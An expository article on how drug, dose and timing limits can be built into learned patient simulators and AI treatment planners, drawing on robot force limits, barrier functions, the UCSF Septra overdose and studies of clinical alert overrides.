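# Safe action spaces for medical AI: building drug, dose and timing limits into learned patient simulators

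## What a patient simulator lets a model do

A learned patient simulator is a model trained on past patient records that predicts a patient's next state from the current state and a proposed treatment. Papers also call it a medical or clinical world model. The term "world model" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and seeing how they turn out. Robots and game-playing programs can practise that way, but a hospital cannot try five doses on one patient and keep the best, so researchers try the doses in a simulator. To do this safely, they first need to define the action space and the action interface. The action space is the full set of treatments a model can propose. The action interface is the format a proposed treatment must follow and the checks it must pass before anyone simulates it, recommends it or carries it out.

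Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models*, a review of the field, write the simulator as a conditional probability:

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the patient's state at time $t$ (blood pressure, laboratory results, organ function, drugs already given) and $a_t$ is the treatment over the next interval. The expression gives the probability of each possible next state, given $s_t$ and $a_t$. Learning these probabilities requires records that link a state, an action and a time interval to the state that followed. Liu and colleagues point out that many clinical datasets lack such records. These datasets hold isolated snapshots, or a series of scans with little detail on the timing and dose of the treatment in between.

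In an invented example, a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and her mean blood pressure has fallen to 58 mmHg. Her doctors want it to be at least 65. They are considering norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels), at either 0.05 or 0.15 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Given her state and one of the doses, the simulator predicts a spread of likely pressures four hours later, centred on, say, 63 for the low dose and 72 for the high one. It can then use a predicted state and the next treatment to predict her state at hour eight, and do the same again for hour twelve. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and any error at hour four becomes part of the input for hour eight.

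A policy is a rule that picks a treatment for each patient state. It can be as simple as "raise the norepinephrine one step if the pressure is under 65", though in this field it is usually a neural network. Planning uses the simulator when choosing a treatment. The planner simulates many treatment sequences, scores each against stated goals and keeps the best. With five doses available at each of six steps, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ sequences. A search that wide will find the sequence the simulator scores highest, whether the score reflects a good treatment or an error in the simulator.

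*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SepsisAgent, which was built from 20,092 intensive-care stays. Its language model proposes several combinations of fluid and vasopressor, queries a learned simulator about each, and then chooses one. Before training the agent, Wu and colleagues tested three general-purpose language models with and without the simulator on 725 patient episodes. Access to the simulator did not make the doses safer. The share of choices that counted as overdosing rose from 2.18% to 2.87% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 1.57% to 1.72% for o3, and barely changed for Gemini-3-Flash (2.58% to 2.60%). The clinicians' share was 0.19%. Adding a short text of guideline advice lowered the models' shares to 1.60%, 0.24% and 1.16%, respectively. Wu and colleagues suggest that an untrained model may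 choose doses that improve the simulated numbers in the short term but worsen the longer-term outcome. Their trained agent did better on these measures, but all the results are estimates from past records.

### Four levels of capability

The word "simulator" covers systems that do very different things. *Beyond Generative AI* (Qazi, Nadeem and Yaqub, 2025) sorts them into four levels. A later review, *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), keeps these levels and specifies the evidence each would need before its output could be interpreted clinically.

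| Level | What the system does | In the sepsis example | Evidence it needs, on top of the levels above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Predicts the future under usual care | "Her pressure will probably be 61 in four hours" | Accurate, well-calibrated forecasts at other hospitals and later dates |
| L2 | Predicts the future under a stated action | "On 0.15 of norepinephrine it will be about 72" | Tests that the forecast moves in the known direction when the action changes |
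| L3 | Compares alternatives for the same patient | "0.15 will serve her better than 0.05" | A defined causal question, enough similar patients on each treatment, agreement with trials |
| L4 | Plans or controls | "Give 0.15 now, then reduce it" | A safety case, staged trials on real patients, monitoring after release |

Most of the systems that Qazi and colleagues reviewed sit at L1 or L2, and few reach L4, partly because of how the models represent treatment. The large models of health records predict the next event in a patient's history, and they treat a prescription as one more event, like a diagnosis or a blood test. They have no separate input for actions, so there is nothing to put a limit on. In robotics, the movement of a probe or tool is already an explicit input with physical limits. Outside robotics, Qazi and colleagues found that researchers rarely define therapy, dose or timing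 as variables with units and safety limits. They recommend building safety constraints into both the model and its interface.

The 2026 review by Fan and colleagues still lists unclear action definitions among the field's weaknesses. Of the 18 recent patient-level systems it tabulates, only SepsisAgent reaches L4. Its table of embodied and population-level systems has six entries at L4, and all six move a probe, a gripper or a catheter.

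The field is also small. Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 records and kept 29. Of those, 14 met their strict definition, which requires a study in a health setting that tests a learned model of how a state evolves, not merely a prediction of one future outcome. More than half of the 14 were available as preprints. The review includes 300 sources in total, but the reviewers added the other 271 by hand as background and recent work.

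### What a treatment has to state

A complete treatment action names the drug, dose, unit, route, start time, interval and duration. "Ceftriaxone, 2 grams, into a vein, starting now, every 24 hours, for seven days" has all seven. A program needs the unit to compare the dose with a maximum, and the interval to calculate the daily total.

"Give fluids" is too vague an action. It could mean a quarter of a litre of saline over 15 minutes or three litres of glucose solution over a day. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, requires a prescription for intravenous fluid to state the type of fluid, the rate and the volume, and it also asks for a plan covering the next 24 hours. Leaving out these details weakens the simulation as well as the safety check, because a simulator that learned from a yes-or-no entry for fluids can at best predict an average response over all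 the volumes that clinicians gave.

An action space can include numeric settings and still lack safety limits. *On the Divergence of Accuracy and Mechanism Consistency* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the more careful definitions, combining continuous settings such as an infusion rate, modes such as heating or cooling, and one-off events such as an injection. Every continuous setting has a bounded range, but the bounds serve to put all the variables on one scale. They come from instrument or physiological limits where those exist and otherwise from percentiles of the data, so they reflect what is measurable or usual, which may not be safe for a given patient. SepsisAgent has a related problem. Its interface takes five levels of each treatment, divided at percentiles of past doses, instead of the millilitres and micrograms a pharmacist would want.

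Designers of a simulator must also decide what counts as one treatment. In *Intervention Granularity Matters*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted which components of care occurred together in 945,707 patient-hours of intensive-care records. Twenty settings of the dialysis circuit appeared only during the 40,604 hours of dialysis. An action that adds one of these settings for a patient who is not on dialysis creates a combination absent from the records, so a simulator trained on them has no basis for predicting what follows.

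Wang and colleagues then took 1,019 moments when a patient went onto a ventilator and changed either one ventilator setting or the whole configuration, copying the new values from a similar real patient. Changing the whole configuration shifted the simulator's prediction more than changing any single setting. This shows that the simulator responds to the settings as a group, but not that either prediction was right. Their practical advice also applies to drugs. Intensive-care records often include a summary dose that converts all of a patient's vasopressors into one unit. An interface that changes the dose of one vasopressor has to recompute this summary, or the simulator will receive contradictory inputs.

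### Kinds of limit, and where they act

Once an action has numbers and units, designers can set limits on it. Paracetamol illustrates the main kinds. A single adult dose should not exceed 1 gram, a fixed limit that a program can check from the order alone. Other limits depend on the patient's state. A very light patient or one with liver disease needs less, and a contraindication (a condition, such as an allergy or pregnancy) rules a drug out. There are also limits on the cumulative amount, and the usual adult maximum for paracetamol is 4 grams in 24 hours. An order for 1 gram every four hours passes the single-dose check every time but reaches 6 grams in a day. To catch this, a system has to keep a record of earlier doses, including any that the patient took at home.

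Each of these can be a hard limit, which the system enforces without exception, or a soft limit, which a user or model can cross but which triggers a warning or penalty. In a hospital, a soft limit is typically an alert that a doctor can override. In machine learning, it is often a reward penalty, meaning points subtracted during training when the policy picks a forbidden option. Liu and colleagues describe a treatment planner for acute kidney injury that uses penalties for breaking clinical rules. Such a penalty discourages a dose without ruling it out. If breaking a rule loses 10 points but the simulator predicts 12 points of benefit, the policy learns to break the rule.

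The same limit also has to apply twice, before the simulation and again before delivery. An action mask removes forbidden options before the policy chooses. This restricts what the model can propose, but it can't catch a pump that someone has programmed in milligrams when the order was in micrograms. An action gate, which blocks or reduces a dose before it enters the simulation or reaches the patient, can catch that error if it is placed at the pump. But if the gate acts only at the pump, the patient may get a treatment that the planner never evaluated. For example, the planner might simulate 0.5 micrograms of norepinephrine and order it based on the result, and the pump might then cut the dose to 0.3.

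### Planning under a limit on harm

Fan and colleagues write the general problem of planning with limits as one formula. It is easier to read in two parts, a goal and a condition on harm:

$$\max_{\bar{a} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}} B(\bar{a}), \quad \text{where} \quad B(\bar{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{i}\, r(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i})\right]$$

$$\Pr_{p_\theta}\big(c(s_{t+i}) > c_{\max}\big) \le \delta \quad \text{for every step } i = 1, \dots, H$$

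The planner looks for the treatment sequence $\bar{a}$ over the next $H$ steps with the highest expected benefit, $B$. The benefit at each step is $r$, a score for clinical goals such as keeping pressure in the right range, and the factor $\gamma$, normally a little below 1, makes later benefits count for less. The sequence must belong to $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}$, the set that guidelines and devices permit, and at every future step, the probability that a measure of harm $c$ exceeds its maximum $c_{\max}$ must be at most a tolerance $\delta$.

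For the patient with sepsis, let $c$ be her mean blood pressure, $c_{\max}$ 100 mmHg and $\delta$ 5%. The planner might run 1,000 rollouts of a candidate sequence and count how many go above 100 mmHg at each step. If 30 do at hour four, that is 3%, which is within the 5% tolerance, so the sequence passes at that step. The tolerance applies to each step separately. Over six steps at 5% each, the chance of at least one breach can be as high as 30%.

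A fixed ceiling on the norepinephrine rate, written into the permitted set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}$, holds however bad the simulator is. The tolerance limits a probability of harm that the simulator itself estimates, as the subscript $p_\theta$ indicates, so its guarantee is only as good as the simulator's calibration for the treatments that the planner explores. Limits that depend on the patient's state are exposed to simulator error only when that state is predicted. For example, a dose rule based on kidney function uses a measurement at the start of a rollout, but by hour twelve it uses a prediction, and any error in that prediction also affects the dose limit.

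A simulator calibrated on ordinary care may still be wrong about the treatments a planner considers, because these go beyond ordinary care. Fan and colleagues describe a typical failure in which an optimiser tends to select actions where the model is "wrong but optimistic". Among thousands of treatment sequences, those with the best scores will include some whose harm the simulator has underestimated.

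A simulator can forecast accurately and still get the effect of an action wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained forecasting models on real records, then raised or lowered one action and checked whether the forecast moved in the known direction. For instance, more vasopressor should mean higher blood pressure. A score of 1 means the forecast always moves the right way, and 0.5 is chance. On four of the five datasets that allowed the test, the most accurate forecaster scored at or below chance. On the two clinical datasets, the models tended to learn the opposite of the true effect. The likely reason is that doctors give vasopressors when blood pressure is low, so high doses and low pressures occur together in the records, and a model can forecast well by learning that association.

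If the formula uses such a simulator, the most dangerous sequences pass the harm check most easily. The simulator predicts that more norepinephrine lowers the pressure, so fewer rollouts exceed 100 mmHg as the dose rises. Only the ceiling in $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}$ would stop these sequences.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct this with an extra training term that penalises responses in the wrong direction. For the drug effects they supplied, the score rose above 0.99 with almost no change in forecasting error. Most of the effects they left out still scored below chance, and the response to vasopressin got worse. The term also corrects only the direction of an effect, not its size, and a dose limit depends on size. Fan and colleagues therefore treat two further safeguards as part of the planner. It should recommend nothing when its uncertainty is high, and a clinician should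 review any recommendation it makes. The uncertainty estimate can also fail. In one study they cite, hiding half of the time points made the forecasts much worse but lowered the model's reported uncertainty.

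## Limits on medical robots and limits on drugs

Medical robots already work under hard limits in physical units, but Qazi and colleagues found that such limits are rare for drugs. The mathematics of a robot's safeguards is easy to copy into a treatment simulator. The safeguards are harder to apply to drugs because a robot can measure the quantity it has to limit many times a second, and most drugs can't be measured that often.

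### A force limit on an ultrasound robot

*A fully autonomous robotic ultrasound system for thyroid scanning* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that presses an ultrasound probe against a person's neck and scans the thyroid gland without human help. It scanned 89 people, 19 of them patients. A sensor on the arm measures the force between probe and neck, with noise of about 0.1 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 10 grams. The controller reads the sensor 100 times a second.

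The controller subtracts the probe's own weight from the reading, compares the rest with a target force and sets the probe's speed towards the neck:

$$v = -\frac{\lambda}{k}\,(F - F^{*})$$

Here $F$ is the measured force, $F^{*}$ is the target force, $\lambda$ is a constant that sets how strongly the robot reacts, and $k$ is the stiffness of the tissue. Su and colleagues put $k$ at 0.125 to 0.5 N per millimetre. If the probe presses too hard, $v$ is negative and the probe moves back.

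The robot's working force range is 2 to 4 N. In a test on nine people, image quality changed little above 2 N, and the team set the maximum at 4 N for comfort and safety. The robot stops automatically if the force exceeds 4.5 N, the arm leaves a work area of 45 cm radius, or the person moves more than 2 cm sideways within a second. Some protections do not depend on software: springs hold the probe, a staff member watches the arm, and the chair has wheels so that the person can roll away.

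Stopping the robot arm doesn't remove the force of the ultrasound probe on the patient's neck, and the force keeps rising if the neck moves forward against the stationary probe. *Contact-Adaptive Robotic Ultrasound Probe Control for Tissue Exploration and Continuous Task-Relevant Visualization* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate safety supervisor that pulls the probe back when the force reaches 5 N or commands stop arriving. Above 4.5 N, the supervisor also blocks commands that would raise the force. The force controller handles movement into the body, and the program that steers by the ultrasound image can't control that movement, so the force limit still holds if the program misreads the image.

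### Shields and barrier functions

A safety shield checks commands and replaces forbidden ones with permitted ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places the shield either before the policy, as an action mask, or after it, as an action gate that corrects only unsafe choices. In either position, the shield should interfere as little as possible.

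A shield has to intervene before a violation becomes unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to brake long before the edge. The shield must keep the car out of every state from which it can no longer stop in time. This requires a model of how the car moves, but the model can be crude as long as it errs on the side of caution.

For a probe, the model can be as simple as a spring. Suppose the contact force is 4 N, the cap is 5 N and the tissue stiffness is 0.5 N/mm. The probe may advance at most

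$$\frac{5\ \text{N} - 4\ \text{N}}{0.5\ \text{N/mm}} = 2\ \text{mm}$$

If the policy proposes a 3 mm movement, which would bring the force to 5.5 N, the shield can substitute 2 mm or hold the probe still.

A control barrier function does the same job for a system that moves continuously. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a function $h(x)$ of the system's state $x$ that is zero or positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. A command $u$ is acceptable if

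$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command. On the right, $\alpha$ is an increasing function that equals zero when $h$ is zero. The inequality therefore allows $h$ to fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all on it. Under the theorem's conditions, a system that starts inside the region and always satisfies the inequality stays inside. When a policy proposes a command that violates the inequality, a filter finds the nearest command that satisfies it.

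*Guarding Force* (2024) uses the maximum force minus the measured force as the barrier, so $h = F_{\max} - F$. In the spring model, force rises at the rate $kv$. Taking $\alpha(h)$ to be a constant $a$ times $h$, the inequality becomes a speed limit:

$$v \le \frac{a\,(F_{\max} - F)}{k}$$

With $a$ equal to 1 per second, the probe in the example may advance at 2 mm per second when the force is 4 N, at 1 mm per second when it is 4.5 N, and not at all at 5 N.

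Suppose the tissue is really twice as stiff as assumed, at 1 N/mm. Frequent measurement makes up for the error here. A controller that updates ten times a second moves only 0.2 mm before its next reading, measures 4.2 N and cuts the speed to 1.6 mm per second. If the tissue stays still, the force approaches 5 N but never exceeds it. With one reading a second, the same controller would move the full 2 mm before checking and reach 6 N.

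A barrier can also keep a surgical instrument away from structures such as large blood vessels. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, added a barrier filter to learned policies for surgical tasks such as picking up a needle, and tested it in simulation and on a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot, with no-go zones standing in for the structures. On some simulated tasks, the policies entered the zone in up to 100% of trials without the filter, which reduced violations to nearly zero. The filter relies on a learned model of how the instrument moves, so a second barrier keeps the instrument close to positions in the training demonstrations, where the model is more reliable.

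### How much of this carries over to a drug

The limit on the probe's force works because a sensor measures that force directly and the controller can predict roughly how it will change in the next fraction of a second. New readings arrive before the force can change much. One actuator controls how hard the probe presses, and the limit and the readings are both in newtons.

Propofol is a good drug for testing these conditions because if any drug meets them, propofol should. It is an anaesthetic infused into a vein by a pump, it acts within minutes, and an anaesthetist watches the patient throughout. However, the concentration that the pump aims for is calculated by a model inside the pump. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues, 2018) states that clinical practice at the time had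 no measurement of this concentration, so earlier safety systems limited the concentration predicted for an average patient. But *Multi-Task Dynamical Systems* (2022) shows that blood pressure responds very differently from one patient to the next under the same infusion, even before surgery and other drugs complicate the response.

The simplest model of an infusion shows how much depends on the patient. Clearance is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. At a constant infusion, the concentration rises until the body removes the drug as fast as the pump delivers it, and then

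$$C_{\text{steady}} = \frac{\text{infusion rate}}{\text{clearance}}$$

A drug given at 100 mg per hour settles at a concentration of 10 mg per litre in a patient with a clearance of 10 litres per hour, and at 20 mg per litre in a patient with a clearance of 5 litres per hour. The same order passes the same dose limit for both patients, but the second gets twice the exposure.

Measuring the concentration helps less than one might hope, because the difference takes time to appear. Suppose that the drug spreads through a volume equivalent to 40 litres in both patients. Their concentrations, in mg per litre, would then be:

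| Time since the infusion began | Clearance 10 L/h | Clearance 5 L/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 6 hours | 7.8 | 10.6 |
| 12 hours | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| 24 hours | 10.0 | 19.0 |

Early on, the concentration depends mainly on the volume the drug spreads through, and clearance matters only later, so a blood sample at two hours would barely distinguish the patients. If staff stopped the infusion at 24 hours, the second patient's concentration would take another five and a half hours to fall from 19 to 9.5.

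A barrier function can be written for this drug too. With a ceiling $C_{\max}$ on the concentration $C$, a volume $V$ and a clearance $CL$, the permitted infusion rate $R$ is

$$R \le CL \cdot C + a\,V\,(C_{\max} - C)$$

At the ceiling the last term is zero, and the pump may deliver at most clearance times $C_{\max}$. For a ceiling of 15 mg per litre, that is 150 mg per hour at a clearance of 10 litres per hour, but only 75 mg per hour at a clearance of 5. If the filter uses a clearance of 10 for a patient whose true clearance is 5, and relies on its own predicted concentration instead of a measurement, it can let the pump run at 150 mg per hour indefinitely. The predicted concentration levels off at 15 mg per litre while the real one rises toward 30. The robot's stiffness value was also wrong by a factor of two, but the force readings corrected for it.

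Errors of this size are plausible because clearance is an estimate. For drugs that the kidneys remove, clinicians usually calculate it from age, weight, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys also remove. When kidneys fail suddenly, creatinine takes a day or more to climb. Until then, the estimate is too high, and so is any dose limit based on it.

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, suggest that medicine has a counterpart to the laws of mechanics: survivable ranges for blood pressure and oxygen, rules for how drugs move through the body, and known patterns of disease. A simulator should reject futures that break them. This is useful for catching nonsense, but the rules are looser than mechanical ones. One of their examples of an impossible future is a tumour that shrinks without treatment, but doctors occasionally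 see that happen. These rules also would not have helped with the infusion above, because both 10 and 20 mg per litre are possible and the rules can't determine which one this patient will reach.

### Late harm, several prescribers and doses above the label

Too much force from a probe usually hurts the patient at once, but a drug can cause harm long after the dose. Someone who has taken a dangerous amount of paracetamol may feel well for the first day while liver damage develops, and some antibiotics can damage hearing after the course has ended. A controller that stops only when harm shows up in its readings will keep giving the drug until then. It needs a limit on something that comes before the harm, such as the dose or the drug exposure, including what remains from previous doses.

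The robot's force controller also has sole control of the probe, whereas a patient's drugs can come from several sources. A patient recovering from an operation may get morphine from a nurse, wear an opioid patch prescribed by a family doctor and take a sleeping tablet from home. Each dose can be within its own maximum, but together they can stop the patient's breathing. A gate on the morphine pump can't control the patch or the tablet, and it can allow for them only if somebody has recorded them. Hospital records often omit medicines from home and doses given in the ambulance, and they often don't show that a patient didn't swallow a tablet. Allergy entries have gaps as well. A blank field may mean that no dose was given or that nobody recorded it, and a program that counts an unrecorded dose as zero will allow too much.

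Units are less of an obstacle, since milligrams are as physical as newtons. But a cap in newtons roughly limits what hurts the patient, while a cap in milligrams limits the dose, and the right dose depends on the patient and the purpose. Some critically ill patients clear certain antibiotics unusually fast. At a clearance of 20 litres per hour, the drug in the example infusion would reach only 5 mg per litre, and a doctor might reasonably exceed the labelled dose to treat the infection. Insulin doses vary even more. A common starting rate in a diabetic emergency is about 0.1 units per kilogram per hour, but toxicologists may give 1 to 10 units per kilogram per hour to someone poisoned with a calcium-channel blocker, a type of heart drug.

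A hard limit at the usual maximum would block that treatment, and one loose enough to allow it would let through a hundredfold error in an ordinary patient. The check must therefore take into account why the patient is getting the drug and who may authorise an exception. Force limits also vary with the task. *What Ranges of Probe Pressure Are Applied During Ultrasound Examinations?*, a systematic review, lists a spine-scanning robot with a working range of 1 to 10 N and a maximum impact force of 15 N, far above the thyroid robot's limit. But an engineer can set the force limit once for a given robot and body part, while an insulin limit may have to change between two patients in neighbouring beds.

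### Where robots fail and where drugs can be measured

Robot limits also fail, so this contrast is easy to overstate. Jeong and colleagues tested their supervisor on a mannequin with an inflatable tube under its surface, which they filled from a syringe to push against the probe. With the target force at 4 N, four of five injections drove the force past the 5 N limit. The robot retreated each time, but the force stayed above the limit for between 0.12 and 1.19 seconds because the surface rose faster than the controller could respond. The test was deliberately harsh, since an organ filling with fluid during surgery would swell over tens of seconds or minutes. Still, the 5 N limit triggered a retreat and did not prevent higher forces.

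Soft tissue is also a problem for no-go zones, because the zones of Hu and colleagues are fixed spheres and cylinders, whereas a real blood vessel shifts when a surgeon pulls on the tissue around it. Their safety proof also assumes that the learned model's error stays within a bound based on observed errors, so it does not cover errors larger than that bound. More generally, Ames and colleagues acknowledge that noise and modelling errors can push a system out of its safe region, though a barrier controller will then steer it back. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) adds that such filters work only when their model and feasibility assumptions hold. Feasibility means that a safe command exists, which is not the case if a patient lurches forward faster than the arm can retreat.

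Some drug effects, however, can be measured continuously. Glucose sensors track the effect of insulin, and a line in an artery measures blood pressure at every heartbeat. Yousefi and colleagues used blood pressure to compensate for not knowing how a patient would respond to propofol. They had blood-pressure response models from ten at-risk patients and simulated anaesthesia in nine of them, with a rule that pressure must not fall by more than half.

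When the safety system had the correct model for each patient, all nine reached an adequate depth of anaesthesia. In practice nobody has that model in advance, so the next version allowed only infusions that were safe under every model in the set. It kept blood pressure within the limit, but most patients never became fully anaesthetised, because every dose had to be safe under the most sensitive model. The final version started with the same rule, then compared each model's prediction with the measured pressure and discarded any model that was off by more than 17 percentage points. The first few minutes of data were enough to rule out the outliers, and all nine patients reached the target depth with blood pressure within the limit.

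This is the drug equivalent of re-reading the force ten times a second, and it is the best argument that a robot-style limit can work for a drug. It also shows the drawback of caution when feedback is missing. Jeong's robot can be made safer by pressing more gently. Its peak force stayed under 4.5 N at every target below 4 N, and Su's tests suggest that image quality hardly drops as long as the force is above 2 N. Propofol leaves less room for caution, since even with the correct models, a stricter rule that blood pressure must not fall by more than 30% or 40% left some patients short of full anaesthesia. Another simulated propofol controller, in *Constrained Control of Depth of Hypnosis During Induction Phase* (2018), guarantees its limit only for a standard patient in each age group and adds a fixed safety margin to cover everyone else.

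The success of Yousefi and colleagues also depends on favorable assumptions. Every simulated patient's true blood-pressure model was in the set, so the system could never discard every correct model. The simulations also assumed that each patient's distribution and clearance of propofol were known, which leaves out the clearance problem. Blood pressure is also an unusually helpful signal because it responds within minutes and a monitor can display it continuously. No monitor continuously measures early liver damage from paracetamol. For harms like that, the limit has to apply to the dose and the estimated exposure, so it is subject to any errors in the patient's record and the clearance estimate.

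## Dose checks in hospital ordering systems and infusion pumps

Hospitals used computers to limit doses long before learned patient simulators existed. Ordering software compares doctors' orders with stored rules, and infusion pumps check the doses nurses program against a list of permitted doses. People rather than models choose these treatments, but the limits are likewise either soft, which users can override, or hard, which they can't. The equipment logs what happens at each limit, and these logs, which cover millions of doses, are some of the best evidence on how people respond to both kinds.

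### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) took 38½ tablets of Septra, a common antibiotic, when the correct dose was one. He was there for a colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic condition that causes repeated infections, and Septra was one of his evening medicines. UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), an interview with a UCSF physician who wrote a book about the case, gives the correct dose. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that the boy took all 38½ tablets, one at a time.

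Salber (2015), in *Wachter's digital doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, a review of the book, explains where the number came from. A resident (a doctor in training) had first written the order by body weight, in milligrams per kilogram. A pharmacist told her to change it so that the dose would be 160 mg, which is one tablet. She typed 160. The order form kept whichever unit came last, so it recorded 160 mg/kg. The tablet count implies that the boy weighed about 38.5 kg:

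$$160\ \text{mg/kg} \times 38.5\ \text{kg} = 6{,}160\ \text{mg}, \qquad \frac{6{,}160\ \text{mg}}{160\ \text{mg per tablet}} = 38.5\ \text{tablets}$$

The number she typed happened to equal the tablet's strength, 160 mg, so the boy got one tablet for every kilogram he weighed. That strength counts only trimethoprim, the antibiotic present in the smaller amount in Septra. He also swallowed about 31 grams of the other antibiotic, sulfamethoxazole.

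Some accounts of the case round the dose up to 39 tablets, and The Hospitalist attributes the error to a wrong number typed into one field. In Salber's more detailed version, the number was correct but entered with the wrong unit. That mistake is harder to spot because both the order and the pharmacist's request would have shown 160.

The Hospitalist reports that the ordering software flagged the dose at each stage, but a person kept it each time. The resident's colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on a US government patient-safety site. The corrected order contained the figure that the pharmacist had asked for, which may be why nobody in the pharmacy noticed the wrong unit. A robot then packed the tablets. Nicholas Carr, who writes about automation on the blog Rough Type, thinks that a pharmacist or technician handling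 the order instead would almost certainly have noticed that something was wrong.

GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) describes a nurse who doubted a boy's dose but decided against asking the head nurse, who was busy. When she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, the system confirmed a dose of 39 tablets. She thought the boy might be in a research program. Salber adds that she was filling in on an unfamiliar ward and that the boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure. Hours later, the boy had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

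The barcode scanner, as designed, compared the drug in the nurse's hand with the order and found a match. The robot also worked from the order. Only the software's alert, which was a soft limit, and people using their own judgement compared the order with anything outside it.

Doctors who use this drug to treat one severe type of pneumonia give up to about 20 mg/kg of trimethoprim a day, split into several doses. The boy's single dose was eight times that daily amount, so even a hard limit set at twice the daily maximum would have stopped it.

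Checks on an order can't catch the error when someone misreads a correct order. PSNet also describes a patient whose doctor ordered 800 mg of intravenous phenytoin, an antiseizure drug. The nurse misread the order as 8,000 mg, and the patient died minutes after the infusion. The dispensing machine held 250 mg vials, so the correct dose needed four and the wrong one needed 32. Catching that error requires a check at the bedside, which is one reason hospitals set limits in pumps as well as in ordering software.

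### What the ordering software checks

When a doctor enters a drug order, the software runs several checks. A dose-range check converts the order to a standard form, such as milligrams per kilogram per dose or milligrams per day, and compares it with a stored minimum and maximum for the patient's age, weight and route. An allergy check compares the drug, and usually its chemical family, with the allergies on record. An interaction check looks up the new drug with each of the patient's current drugs in a table of dangerous combinations, and any match can produce an alert. Many systems also compare the order with laboratory results, for instance to lower the dose when the kidneys are failing.

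These checks need a complete list of the patient's drugs and separate fields for drug, dose, unit and route. Checks on orders written by language models also need these separate fields.

Most studies find that computerized alerts improve prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported a benefit. In studies where the effect could be traced to one kind of alert, dose-range checks helped in six of seven and allergy checks in all four. Benefits were less common in the stronger study designs, appearing in 8 of 13 randomized trials compared with 50 of 56 before-and-after or time-series studies. Seven of the eleven studies that measured patient outcomes found an improvement. Most of the 69 studies failed the reviewers' quality criteria.

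A rapid review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, reaches a similar conclusion for adult patients. It rates the evidence that alerts reduce medication errors as moderate and the evidence that they reduce harm from drugs as low. In the most rigorous analysis it cites, the odds of an error were about a quarter lower with ordering systems that had alerts than with care that had none, but the uncertainty range extended from a two-thirds reduction to an increase of nearly 80%. The same analysis found clearer evidence for improving a hospital's existing alerts, which cut the odds of an error by 15% and the odds of harm by 18%.

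### How often people override alerts

Across 23 studies in the AHRQ review, clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Reviewers then judged whether each override was appropriate, and the answer depended heavily on the kind of alert:

| Kind of alert | Share of overrides judged appropriate, lowest to highest study |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 27–88% |
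| Drug interaction | 0–95% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 14–57% |

An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the overrides were appropriate. Suppose a hospital's software produces 100 dose alerts, doctors override 75 of them, and two-thirds of those overrides are appropriate, with both rates near the middle of the ranges above. Then 50 alerts were needless interruptions, 25 were warnings that doctors wrongly overrode, and 25 led doctors to change something. Forcing doctors to follow every alert would correct the 25 mistakes but create 50 new ones.

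Clinicians mostly override alerts for sensible reasons, such as that the patient has tolerated the drug before, the benefit outweighs the risk, no reasonable alternative exists, or the doctor plans to monitor the patient. Most alert systems are also imprecise. In another set of studies in the AHRQ review, between 8% and 83% of alerts were clinically relevant, with most results between 20% and 40%. The systems with the best results took the patient's other illnesses and laboratory results into account. In one test on the same patients, a product that tailored its alerts to the patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts than its competitor and was better at finding real problems.

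Low-value alerts can harm patients as well as waste clinicians' time. PSNet cites a study in which primary-care clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs received more than 100 alerts a day. Overriding then becomes a habit, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes, and clinicians also override the alerts that matter. Inappropriate overrides lead to more harm than appropriate ones, according to the AHRQ review. Removing alerts can therefore improve safety. Two studies of allergy alerts for penicillin and related antibiotics found that reducing inappropriate alerts led to safer prescribing with no rise in severe reactions.

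### Reminders, warnings and refusals

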